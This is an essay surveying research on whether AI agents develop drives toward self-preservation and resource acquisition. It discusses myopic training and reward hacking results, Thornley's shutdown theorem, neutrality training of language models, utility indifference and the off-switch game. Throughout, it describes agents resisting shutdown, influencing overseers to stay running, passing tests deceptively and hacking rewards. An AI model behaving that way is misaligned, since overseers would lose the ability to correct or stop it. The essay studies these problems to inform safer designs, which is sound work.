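None of these experiments tested whether an agent resists shutdown, but the third has the same structure as the survival calculation. The agent gives up a little reward by taking extra steps to prevent something from ending its run before it can earn more. Even ten extra steps would reduce its reward by only 0.10, and the second box is worth 1. Farquhar and colleagues found that hacking became more likely as they lengthened the horizon over which the agent optimised. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives rates from the original team's released data for a version with a neural network. The ordinary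 agent hacked in 91.5 per cent of cases, while the MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent.

This is good evidence that myopic training can remove a particular incentive, at least in simple settings with a well-informed overseer. The source of the approval matters a great deal. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the results a fixed copy of the model got when it finished the job. The agent soon learned to pass nationality to that copy, and the hacking returned although the optimisation was still myopic. Heath used a learned model instead of a perfect overseer to give approval. The best run had no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. That run had about 1,500 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may not have learned the task.

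Approval can also reintroduce self-preservation. If an overseer approves whenever a myopically trained robot recharges its battery or steps away from a fire, the robot will learn to do both. It will look after itself because the overseer thinks ahead, even though its training gives no weight to future rewards.

### How foresight can return

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that agents trained myopically can still act over long periods. They compare these agents to language models, which learn to predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and yet write coherent paragraphs. They add that if developers successfully give a model a "character", it may pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never rewarded. Myopic training therefore removes one source of far-sighted behaviour, but such behaviour can still come from other sources.

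It can also be hard to tell how short-sighted a training process is. *Scheming AIs* (2023) points out that in a transformer, the design behind most language models, training rewards computation at one token that also helps with later tokens. Anyone who took "predict the next token" as the whole objective would therefore underestimate how far ahead the training reaches. Developers can also introduce a longer horizon when they choose among trained models. If they trained twenty models on single-step rewards and kept whichever made the most money over a year, their choice would favour planning for the year, although none of the training steps did.

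*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) raises the possibility that a chain of short-sighted agents could cooperate on a long-term project if they followed functional decision theory. Under this theory, an agent chooses as if it were deciding for every system that reasons the way it does. Suppose that at each step an agent can give up 1 unit of reward so that its successor at the next step gets 3. An agent that cares only about its own step would normally refuse. But if it reasons that its predecessor follows the same procedure and so makes the same choice, giving up the 1 unit appears to bring a net gain of 2. This is speculative, and it requires a model to adopt an unusual theory of choice.

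Myopia is still useful despite these possibilities. In a discussion of *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, one commenter notes that training rewards secret power-seeking only if it brings a benefit within the period the training covers, which is currently quite short. The commenter agrees that long-term desires could arise by accident, but says this supports "this might happen" rather than "this is doomed". That conclusion seems right. Short-sighted training makes some drives less likely, but we would still need to check whether a given agent lacks them.

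### The case against long-term planning agents

The best-known policy argument about horizons is in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a *Science* article by Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It concerns long-term planning agents, which are algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer those they expect to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Cohen and colleagues argue that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this in sufficiently capable ones. They conclude that governments should not let developers build them.

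The argument would fail as a claim of inevitability. The agent that earns −1 per step fits the definition if its makers designed it to plan, yet it would choose to be shut down. An agent whose long-term goal is for people to stay in charge also fits. Lead author Michael Cohen accepts this in an interview with the Center for AI Policy, saying that it "would be invalid" to go straight from the definition to bad outcomes, and that some long-term planning agents would in theory be "not only benign but magnificent". But Cohen thinks nobody knows how to make them.

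Cohen gives a technical argument that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably seize control of its reward and then spend resources on removing anything that might interrupt it. The argument depends on further assumptions. The agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and seek information when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. It must not rule out in advance that it could earn more reward by interfering with the channel that delivers it. Experimenting with that channel must not require the agent to give up too much, and a takeover must be possible.

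A longer time horizon makes survival worth more to an agent that can keep earning reward. If the agent can get a reward of 1 at every future step, its total discounted future reward is γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. A one-in-a-thousand chance of shutdown then lowers its expected reward by about 1 when γ = 0.999 and by about 100 when γ = 0.99999. As γ approaches 1, even unlikely threats become worth giving up a lot of reward to remove. This is a serious concern for agents with open-ended positive rewards, but it matters little for an agent whose task ends at step 3.

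The policy can be justified even if only some capable long-term planners would resist control, because regulators can't tell which ones are dangerous. Suppose that 10 per cent are dangerous, that every safe one passes a safety test, and that 95 per cent of the dangerous ones also pass because they recognise the test and behave. About 9.5 per cent of those that pass are then still dangerous. A regulator could consider that too high a risk to take with systems able to escape control. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley centre where Cohen was a research fellow, describes the underlying dilemma that a realistic test of whether an agent would escape might give it the chance to do so.

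A ban on all capable planners would be much harder to justify if only one in a billion were dangerous, or if engineers could inspect an agent's goals directly. Cohen says that regulators should relax the rules as the science improves.

In the Human Progress essay, Boudry denies that long-horizon objectives inevitably produce a drive for self-preservation. That is correct, but it doesn't refute Cohen's argument. Boudry proposes giving AI systems goals that are conditional and time-bounded, such as optimising for something "only while you are running". The time limit helps, as the three-step task shows, but the condition may not. An agent that earns rewards only while it is running is the agent in the first example, which gives up 9 units of reward to stay on once γ exceeds 0.9. The condition would remove this incentive only if the agent counted being off as no worse than running, and ensuring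 that is a separate design problem.

### Does skill at long tasks imply far-reaching goals?

Developers have a commercial reason to build agents that can handle long tasks. Cohen (2026), in *The loss of control of AI*, a talk on training methods, lists myopia among the possible solutions to loss of control but warns that all of them seem to make systems less capable. As an example of what might be lost, Farquhar and colleagues cite a move the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, which expert observers first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer who could not see the point of such a move would not approve it, so a MONA agent would be unlikely to learn it.

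*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) gives a reason to expect skill at long tasks and foresight to go together. It finds that language-model agents fail at long tasks when they choose whichever next step looks best, because they make early commitments they can't undo. Searching through more options doesn't help if the agent still scores each step the same way. To plan reliably, the agent has to evaluate future outcomes explicitly, carry their value back to present choices, and avoid committing too early. The sum γ + γ² + γ³ + … also carries future value back to the present when it gives an agent a reason to survive. An agent that becomes good at long tasks this way therefore has part of what it would need to see why a shutdown matters.

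The agent still need not care about anything after the task ends, and the foresight need not be its own. The MONA agent in the camera experiment completed a many-step task even though its training optimised only one step at a time, because the overseer's approval supplied the foresight about later steps.

The length of an agent's assignment may matter more than its skill. Suppose an agent weights each day equally, and each day it stays on is worth 1 to its project. If the project lasts 30 days, the agent would lose 30 if it were shut down at the start and 1 if it were shut down on the last morning. If its job is to keep a company profitable indefinitely, the potential loss never shrinks. A developer could test for this difference by threatening to shut an agent down at several points in a long project. If the agent resists only for the sake of the project, its resistance should weaken as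 the deadline approaches.

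## Can an agent that plans far ahead be indifferent to shutdown?

The agent that earns −1 per step shows that a long horizon doesn't always lead an agent to resist shutdown, but this agent prefers being shut down to doing any work for its owner. A more useful counterexample would be an agent that plans far ahead, works competently and still leaves its off switch alone.

Even if such an agent is possible, people could rely on it only if training would produce it and it stayed indifferent to shutdown. It might rewrite itself or build a less restrained successor.

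### Thornley's theorem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes the best formal case for resistance in *The shutdown problem* (2024). Thornley considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Suppose the probability of a press is 0.5 if the agent leaves the button alone, 0.1 if it tries to prevent a press and 0.9 if it tries to cause one. Thornley proves that if the agent meets six conditions and prefers what follows when nobody presses the button to what follows when somebody does, it will reliably try to prevent a press. If it has the opposite preference, it will try to cause one.

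| Condition | In plain words | Could a useful agent lack it? |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Which of two prospects the agent prefers doesn't depend on what else is on offer | Perhaps |
| Backward Induction | It thinks at least one step ahead and predicts its own next choice | Hardly |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It doesn't mind tampering with the button in itself | Yes, but the aversion to tampering may have gaps |
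| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between equally good prospects makes no difference to it | Perhaps, but with no clear benefit |
| Transitivity | If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C | Perhaps, but with no clear benefit |
| Better Chances | It prefers a higher probability of whatever it prefers | Hardly |

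The last column follows Thornley's own assessment. In the proof, the agent doesn't mind tampering, and tampering has no drawback in this set-up, so the agent's options differ only in the probabilities of their outcomes. Preventing the button press raises the chance of the outcome the agent prefers from 0.5 to 0.9, so by Better Chances it prefers to prevent the press.

This supplies one missing step in the coffee argument, from having an overall preference for staying on to acting on it, but it doesn't show that an agent has that preference. Two further theorems address whether it does. Both add a condition called Completeness, which requires the agent, given any two prospects, either to prefer one or to regard them as exactly equal in value.

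Thornley gives the example of an agent that can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. For runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. Suppose it values 3 facts in a short run and 3 in a long run equally. Since it prefers 4 facts in a long run to 3 in a long run, it must also prefer 4 in a long run to 3 in a short one. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, so it has a reason to influence the shutdown button.

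The remaining theorem is about patience. Suppose an agent would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and doesn't care about having an extra day in which it finds nothing. Then it will give up 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding 101 tomorrow. More patient agents will give up more, but the theorem doesn't establish whether an agent will do so to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed or to cause it to be pressed.

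### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Thornley's solution is to give up Completeness. People's preferences often seem to be incomplete. Someone may have no preference between a career in law and one in music, and still have none after the law firm adds £500 to its offer. If they had valued the two careers exactly equally, the extra £500 would have made them prefer law.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, where a run is everything that happens until shutdown. Suppose an agent on a small grid can reach a coin worth 2 before it shuts down. If it first steps on a button that delays shutdown, it can reach a coin worth 4 instead. An ordinary coin-collecting agent always presses the button. An agent trained Thornley's way prefers the coin worth 2 to no coin in a short run, and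 the coin worth 4 to one worth 2 in a long run, but it has no preference between a short run with the coin worth 2 and a long run with the coin worth 4. It picks a length at random and then collects the most valuable coin it can reach in that time.

Choosing at random would be alarming if the agent also chose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley answers that outside such simple grids, every action leaves some chance of each length, so the agent is choosing between gambles. He adds the premise that a competent agent with no preference between lengths won't give anything up to make one of them more likely, which he calls neutrality. In his example, a wheel decides your flavour of ice cream, and if you have no preference between the flavours, you won't pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel.

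In his worked case, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting it.

| | Total if shut down early | Total if shut down late | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown yields more paperclips at each length (1 rather than 0, and 3 rather than 2), so the agent allows it. This works only if resisting reduces the number of paperclips made in a given length of time. Thornley argues that it nearly always does, because resisting uses time and energy that could otherwise go into making paperclips.

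A neutral agent can still plan ahead. Under some further conditions, it behaves like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't change the probability of being shut down at any given time, though it needn't actually believe this. Suppose it can earn its user either $1 now or $3 at the next step, if it is still on then. If it gives equal weight to being shut down before the next step and to staying on for it, it scores the first option at 1 + 1 = 2 and the second at 0 + 3 = 3, so it chooses the second. Designers can set the weights so that it plans as if early shutdown were unlikely.

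A neutral agent can also look after its body. Thornley defines shutdown as the arrival of a particular signal, so being hit by a car doesn't count as shutdown. His example is a rubbish-collecting robot that will receive the signal after four steps whatever it does. If it crosses a busy road, it has an even chance of earning 4 or nothing, for an average of 2. If it waits one step for the traffic to clear, it earns 3, so it waits.

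These preferences are consistent, and an agent that has them can plan far ahead and avoid damage without giving up anything to prevent its own shutdown. So a long time horizon doesn't make resistance to shutdown inevitable, even in an agent that does useful work.

### Training agents to be neutral

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first trained simple grid agents to be neutral about how long a run lasts. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. The agent plays the same grid 32 times, and a coin earns less reward the more often the agent has chosen a run of that length. The agent earns the most reward by varying the length of its runs and collecting all it can in each one.

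A neutrality score of 0 means that an agent always picks the same length, and 1 means that it picks each of two lengths half the time. On grids they had not seen, ordinary agents scored 0.00, while those trained to be neutral scored 0.75 or 0.77 depending on the learning algorithm. An agent that picked one length 79 per cent of the time would score 0.74. The neutral agents also collected a larger share of the coins available for their chosen length, 0.74 against 0.67 and 0.64. That share doesn't count the coins an agent misses by choosing a short run.

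Cullen and colleagues then fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the grids. With ordinary rewards, it chose the longer run with the better coin on all 1,000 test prompts. With the new rewards, it chose that run on 436 prompts and the best short run on the other 564, so it always took the best coin available for the run length it chose.

In a test closer to real shutdown, the model could stay on longer by influencing a human overseer. The ordinary version did so 91 per cent of the time and the neutral version 47 per cent. This is weaker evidence of neutrality than it looks, because a model that had learned to choose at random would also score about 50 per cent.

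A later version of *Towards shutdownable agents* has a better test, with two larger models and 500 prompts built like the paperclip case. In these prompts, influencing shutdown raises the expected score overall but lowers the score for each length.

| | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, after | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
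| Share of prompts on which this was the likeliest choice | 59% | 0.6% | 53% | 0% |

The training had not included prompts like these, and random choice doesn't explain scores so far below one half. But a fully neutral agent would score 0. The Llama model also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so was better for every length, which suggests that it had partly learned to avoid such options. All of these models were choosing from lists of options in written scenarios, where there was no real switch to protect.

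### What neutrality costs

In the coin example, the ordinary agent always collects 4 and the neutral agent averages 3. Thorstad points out that this loss can grow without limit as the longer run becomes more valuable. If the longer run were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51. An agent that chooses between two lengths equally often can't lose more than half of what was available, but if it chose equally often among ten lengths and only one yielded anything, it would lose 90 per cent.

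Thorstad compares a neutral agent to someone who decides not to pay their taxes because they will be richer that way whether or not they go to jail. This person's mistake is to ignore that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley discusses a similar case and replies that this is a mistake only for someone who would rather pay and stay free than not pay and go to jail. A neutral agent has no such preference between a short run and a long one, so it isn't reasoning badly from its own preferences.

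A neutral agent's user can still lose a great deal. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 by working, with a 99 per cent chance of staying on to earn $100 more, or $2 by stealing, with a 1 per cent chance of staying on to earn the same $100. The user can expect about $100 from work and $3 from theft. The neutral agent steals, because stealing earns more whether shutdown comes early ($2 against $1) or late ($102 against $101). Thornley answers that the agent will then let people switch it off and retrain it to care about the law. That is an advantage over an agent that steals and resists shutdown, provided someone notices the theft and can undo the harm.

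### Paying an agent to accept shutdown

An older proposal, utility indifference, keeps the agent's preferences complete and compensates it for being off. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares and colleagues, examines the proposal, building on work by Stuart Armstrong. If staying on is worth 10 to the agent and being off is worth 0, the designers add a bonus of 10 for being off, and they adjust the bonus whenever the value of staying on changes. The agent then has no reason to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button. The proposal gives up Option Set Independence, one of the conditions in Thornley's theorem.

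This design is also a counterexample to the claim that instrumental drives are inevitable, but a fragile one. The agent acts as though nobody will ever press the button, so it has no reason to keep the button working. It would sell the button's wire for scrap, even for a penny. It would also start a ten-year project the day before an almost certain shutdown.

Soares and colleagues identified a stranger problem, which they called managing the news. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether staying on is worth 10 or 0. Staying on is worth 5 on average, so the shutdown bonus is 5. The agent can arrange for someone to press the button whenever staying on would be worth 0. Staying on is then worth 10 whenever nobody presses the button, so the bonus rises to 10 and the agent gets 10 whatever happens. Neutral agents have a version of the same flaw. In Thornley's example, a neutral agent builds a robot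 in advance that will resist shutdown only if the news is good, although a building cost of $1 is enough to deter the agent.

### An agent whose goal is to be off

In *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2025), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose making shutdown the agent's final goal, so that it does useful work in order to be shut down. Its owners might promise to press a shutdown button once the work is done. The agent must not be able to press the button itself. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that in a similar design, an agent that can switch itself off will do that instead of its job, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful.

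Such an agent would never resist shutdown, but like the suicidal agent that Martin and colleagues warn about, it might threaten people to get itself shut down. A longer horizon makes this agent more likely to behave well. Suppose shutdown is worth 1 to it and would come after 100 steps if it does its job, or after 3 if it successfully threatens someone. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the job is worth 0.37 and the threat 0.97. With γ = 0.9999, they are worth 0.990 and 0.9997, so the job is the better choice if the threat has even a 2 per cent chance of failing and leaving the agent on for good.

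### Deferring to someone who knows better

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the agent a reason to keep its off switch working, whereas the designs discussed so far remove or reverse its preference for staying on. The robot's goal is to do whatever its user wants, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the user decides whether to switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the robot's uncertainty explicit by adding a first move in which Nature sets the action's value, which only the user knows.

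Suppose a household robot is about to shred a pile of old papers. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that they are rubbish, in which case shredding them is worth 10 to the user, and a 30 per cent chance that the user needs them, in which case shredding them is worth −20.

- Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting for a user who always chooses correctly is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

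The robot gains 6 by letting the user decide whether to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational user, waiting for that decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The gain comes from the information in the user's choice. If the user pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.5, and the robot would do better to disable the switch and act.

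Real users make some mistakes but choose better than chance. If the user makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 13e, which is better than acting as long as e is below about 0.46. But if the robot is 99 per cent sure that the papers are rubbish, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9 − 10.1e, so it will wait only if the user errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes not defer, and point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

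In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth gives two reasons to doubt this result. An AI agent might not value learning, and even one that does might not be certain to learn what people actually want. The first reason matters because the proof resembles a theorem that free information never hurts, which holds for agents that maximise expected utility but not for agents that follow some other rules of choice. If the user is perfect, though, waiting is at least as good as acting in every case, so most sensible rules would still favour it. The objection is stronger when the user can make mistakes.

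Neth's second reason seems more serious, because the robot relies on its own estimate of the user's reliability. A robot that wrongly believed its user was mistaken half the time would value waiting at 0.5 and shred the papers, even if the user had never made a mistake. So uncertainty about its goal can give an agent a reason to defer only if the agent also has a fairly accurate view of the people it defers to. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this approach with incomplete preferences like Thornley's. It treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which a machine assists a person whose preferences it has to learn.

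### Being asked to stop

Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorem leaves out the request that usually comes before a shutdown. His example is his dog, who picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog prefers eating it to not eating it, but once told to drop it, he prefers to drop it. An agent could likewise prefer to stay on in general but prefer to shut down when asked.

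A request to stop can change an agent's choice by changing its beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks that carrying on has a 99 per cent chance of gaining 5 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 200. On average, carrying on is worth about 3, which is better than stopping. Its user always asks it to stop when disaster is coming, and asks one time in twenty when it isn't. After a request, the chance of disaster rises to about 17 per cent and carrying on is worth about −29, so the agent should stop.

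An agent that cares about people's wishes may not mind tampering with its shutdown button on an ordinary day, but it will mind after someone has told it to shut down, because tampering would then defy that person's wishes. It then violates Thornley's condition of Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

Thornley doubts that developers could rely on training an agent to be averse to preventing presses of the shutdown button. An agent can prevent a press by blocking the button, misleading people, bargaining with them, building a decoy button or copying itself elsewhere. Training against some of these methods may leave others untouched, and an aversion strong enough in training may be too weak later, when the agent has more to gain by preventing a press. Thorstad replies that developers would need to train this particular aversion only if the agent were otherwise disposed to ignore people's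 wishes, and that imperfect alignment doesn't imply such an extreme disposition.

Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't establish such a disposition. But a preference for obeying requests doesn't by itself stop an agent from trying to avoid receiving them. A dog that obeys "drop it" may still learn to eat behind a bush to avoid hearing the command. Thorstad's own statement of the shutdown problem requires that agents not try to prevent requests, which a preference for obeying requests if they are made doesn't guarantee.

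### Would these agents stay as they are?

Omohundro expected agents with inconsistent preferences to rewrite themselves, and incomplete preferences might seem to give an agent the same reason to do so. Thornley replies that the gaps in a neutral agent's preferences appear only when it has to choose between runs that are certain to differ in length. In real use, where every action leaves some chance of each length, its preferences can be complete. They still violate Independence, another standard axiom, and philosophers have described series of trades that exploit agents who violate it. Thornley therefore concedes that a neutral agent might have some incentive to change its preferences. He expects that doing so would be difficult and take significant resources, and that the agent would choose the method that takes the fewest, which people would probably notice.

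An agent can also leave itself unchanged but build other agents that are not neutral. According to one reply in the discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents*, same-length preferences alone do not rule this out. But exact copies of a neutral agent would be neutral too, and building capable agents that are not neutral would probably require a separate training process. A neutral agent might also block its shutdown button by accident. Thornley imagines one that builds a paperclip factory on top of the button because the site is convenient. Having several independent ways to switch the agent off would largely solve that problem.

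A different problem affects the robot in the off-switch game, which has less reason to wait as it becomes surer of what its user wants. A long life makes this worse by giving it more time to learn. A robot that has watched the same user for ten years may be 99 per cent sure about the papers, and will then wait only if it also considers the user almost infallible. None of these problems means that every such agent must come to resist shutdown, but a developer would have to deal with all of them.

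### Would ordinary training produce them?

The ordinary grid agents scored 0.00 for neutrality because their rewards did not encourage them to vary the length of a run, so they learned to choose whichever length brought more coins. The two larger language models already had a similar preference before Cullen and colleagues trained them. On the test prompts, Qwen gave the longer runs an average probability of 99.5 per cent, and Llama gave them 79 per cent. Choosing a longer run from a list is not yet shutdown resistance, since it need not involve defying anyone. But according to Thornley's theorem, a capable agent would act on this kind of preference.

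Neutrality therefore seems unlikely to appear unless developers aim for it. Thornley thinks it should be easier to train than full alignment, because the length of a run is easy to observe and so can be rewarded accurately. Cullen and colleagues have yet to test whether it holds up better than other safeguards in unfamiliar situations. Deference to shutdown requests could come from more ordinary training, if that training included plenty of them. Some learning algorithms are also designed so that interruptions don't affect what they learn.

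Developers would also have to want a neutral agent. A company that judged its agents only by how many coins they collected would discard the neutral one, because it collects three coins for every four its rival collects.

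## Does every goal call for more resources?

Convergence arguments most often predict two drives, self-preservation and resource acquisition. Resource acquisition seems to follow from having a body even more directly than self-preservation does, because all hardware uses matter, energy, space and time. For example, an agent that is indifferent to shutdown still needs electricity while it runs.

The physics behind this premise is well established. In *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, Reilly and Lloyd (2025) describe how much energy computation requires. In time t, a system with energy E can perform at most 2Et/πħ logical operations, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Erasing a bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. A computer could in principle calculate without erasing anything, but real computers make errors, and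 correcting them uses energy in proportion to the length of the calculation.

Every operation therefore uses energy, but an agent doesn't necessarily need an unlimited number of operations. By Reilly and Lloyd's figures, a modern transistor uses about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, so a calculation of 10¹⁸ operations uses about 100 joules, which a human body uses in a second. An agent that only wanted the result would need a computer and those 100 joules, and having more energy would not change the answer.

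Achieving a goal physically requires some resources, but a drive to acquire more follows only if more would keep helping. Omohundro includes this condition in a one-sentence version of the argument: if you want to play good chess "and having more resources helps you play better chess", you should try to get more.

Without that condition, the conclusion is much weaker. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) shows that if an agent gains new plans without losing any old ones or making them worse, its best available plan can't get worse, though it may not get better. Formal work on power-seeking likewise treats power as keeping options open. In practice, however, acquiring resources takes time and can provoke a response.

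### When investing pays

Suppose a machine makes one paperclip per step, and its goal is to make as many as it can in the time available. It can also spend ten steps building a second machine, making no paperclips meanwhile, after which the pair make two per step. Over N steps it makes N paperclips if it simply works and 2(N − 10) if it builds first, so building pays when

2(N − 10) > N, which means N > 20.

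With 40 steps left, building first yields 60 paperclips instead of 40. With 15 left, it yields 10 instead of 15.

Over a long horizon, the effect can be large. If every further doubling also takes ten steps, a machine with 100 steps should spend the first 80 building and then make 5,120 paperclips in the last 20. Without building, it would make 100. Anyone who watched only the first 80 steps would see it only acquiring machines. The resource argument is strongest in cases like this, where the goal is open-ended, there is plenty of time and nobody interferes.

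Now suppose the goal is to make fifteen paperclips within forty steps, and extra paperclips are worth nothing. The machine finishes at step 15 if it starts making paperclips right away and at step 18 if it builds first. It achieves its goal either way, so it has no reason to build, even though it has twice the time that made building worthwhile before. A cap removes the reason to build only if the machine can reach it without building. A machine that had to make fifty paperclips in forty steps would still need to build.

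### How sure is sure enough?

Bostrom replies that even an agent that wants only 32 paperclips could pursue resources without limit. It can never be completely certain that it has made 32 good ones, so it may keep testing them and acquiring more resources for the tests.

The fifteen-paperclip machine has 25 steps left over and no other use for them. Suppose it puts its chance of having succeeded at 99 per cent, and each check, with any repairs, removes nine-tenths of the remaining chance of failure. The checks raise its chance of success by 0.009, then 0.0009, then 0.00009, and so on. The gains never reach zero, so a maximiser will keep checking as long as it gives up nothing by doing so.

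Bostrom explicitly requires that the agent face no relevant drawback and have no better use for its time. If each check were as bad for the machine as a 0.0005 drop in its probability of success, it would stop after two. The checks also have to keep reducing the doubt. If the machine uses the same faulty camera every time, the tenth check will remove almost none of the doubt left after the ninth.

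The agent must also lack a stopping rule. A machine designed to stop once it is 99.9 per cent sure would check once. In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon suggested agents of this kind, which accept any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, warn that building a second, powerful agent to do the job would also be good enough. A designer would need to add something else, such as a preference for the acceptable plan that uses the fewest resources.

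Bostrom expects that a superintelligence with mature technology could acquire more resources with very little effort. A single self-replicating space probe could eventually bring in the resources of a large part of the universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build defences for it and computers for planning.

Discounting would not by itself end this expansion. If a probe costs c and brings back R after d years, it is worth launching when

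γᵈ × R > c.

This condition depends on the travel time but not on the launch date, because delaying the launch discounts the cost and the return equally. With γ = 0.99 per year and a return after 1,000 years, the return R must be about 23,000 times the cost c. An agent that wants the resources only to remove a small doubt about whether it has made fifteen paperclips may not find the probe worthwhile.

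*Can the AI be satisfied*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI with many complicated goals will probably have at least one that can never be fully satisfied. It draws a comparison with human preferences. The desire for air is easy to satisfy. A diver who runs out will fight to reach the surface, but few people stockpile oxygen at home. The wish to make the world better is much harder to satisfy, so a person with both preferences is insatiable overall.

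The arithmetic is right. If an agent values fifteen paperclips and also values each star it photographs at 0.001, it will want more telescopes once the paperclips are made. But it won't give up something it values at 0.01 to photograph one more star. An agent with many goals may also have one that rules out taking resources from people, as Thorstad's respect for the law rules out robbing a bank. Such an agent could still claim an uninhabited asteroid.

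### Resources in places the agent doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask what an agent would do with a part of the universe whose condition doesn't matter to it. Their model works as follows:

1. The universe consists of separate regions, each in some state.
2. The agent has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions at each step. What it can do in a region depends on what it allocates there, though it can always do nothing.
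3. Its actions change a region's state and may use up resources or produce new ones, which go into the pool.
4. At the end, the agent scores the state of each region and adds up the scores. It chooses the strategy with the highest total.

An agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in a region that uses up none of the resources put into it and produces new ones. The paper's example is solar panels, which take energy to build and later return it. The formal definition is stricter. It requires every action to preserve the resources it uses, so panels that took years to return their energy would not qualify.

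Suppose an agent cares about a workshop but is indifferent to a nearby forest. With its own resources it can make 40 paperclips in the workshop, each worth 1. With wood from the forest it can make 60, and gathering the wood yields more resources than it uses. The forest adds the same score to every plan, so only what happens in the workshop affects which plan is best, and any plan that leaves the forest alone scores lower than one that uses its wood. The main theorem generalises this case. If an agent is indifferent to a region but could use its resources to achieve a better outcome elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy takes some resources from that region.

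The agent can care somewhat about the forest and still take wood. If its scores for the best and worst states of the forest differ by 15, it will take wood because 60 is more than 40 + 15. If they differ by 25, the theorem no longer applies, and an agent that gave 25 to an untouched forest and 0 to a felled one would leave the forest alone.

The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent that wants only fifteen paperclips, because the wood can't improve on what the agent already achieves. A weaker result still shows that if a cheap lunch is available that uses only resources the agent would otherwise leave idle, at least one of its optimal strategies takes it. Leaving the forest alone is equally good by the agent's standards, so its goal gives it no reason either to cut down the trees or to spare them.

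The main theorem guarantees only that the agent takes something. To show how it might take nearly everything, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a string of bits. At each step, the agent can burn a bit, permanently scrambling it, to gain one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit to flip a bit from 0 to 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

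Suppose the agent doesn't care about region h, which has eight bits, and the other regions contain eight 0s. The agent's best strategy is to burn all eight bits in h and use the energy to turn the eight 0s into 1s. If the agent wanted only four 1s, it could burn four of the 0s outside h and flip the other four, without touching h.

### What the theorem depends on

| Assumption | What may happen without it |
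|---|---|
| The agent is indifferent to the region, or nearly so | It leaves the region alone, or rebuilds it to its own taste |
| Taking the resources uses up none of the agent's own | It takes them only if the gain exceeds the cost |
| More resources make a better outcome possible elsewhere | Taking them and leaving them can be equally good |
| Regions affect one another only through the agent's resources | Damage in one region can spoil another that the agent values |
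| Only the final state matters | Delay, or an objection to theft, can outweigh the gain |
| The agent finds the best strategy | It may overlook the resources |
| The agent can predict how others will respond | It has to allow for retaliation |

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge several of these limits. A perfect maximiser would have to be "more or less omniscient", and real regions have no sharp boundaries. They argue that a sufficiently powerful approximate maximiser would still probably strip a region of its resources if it could work out how.

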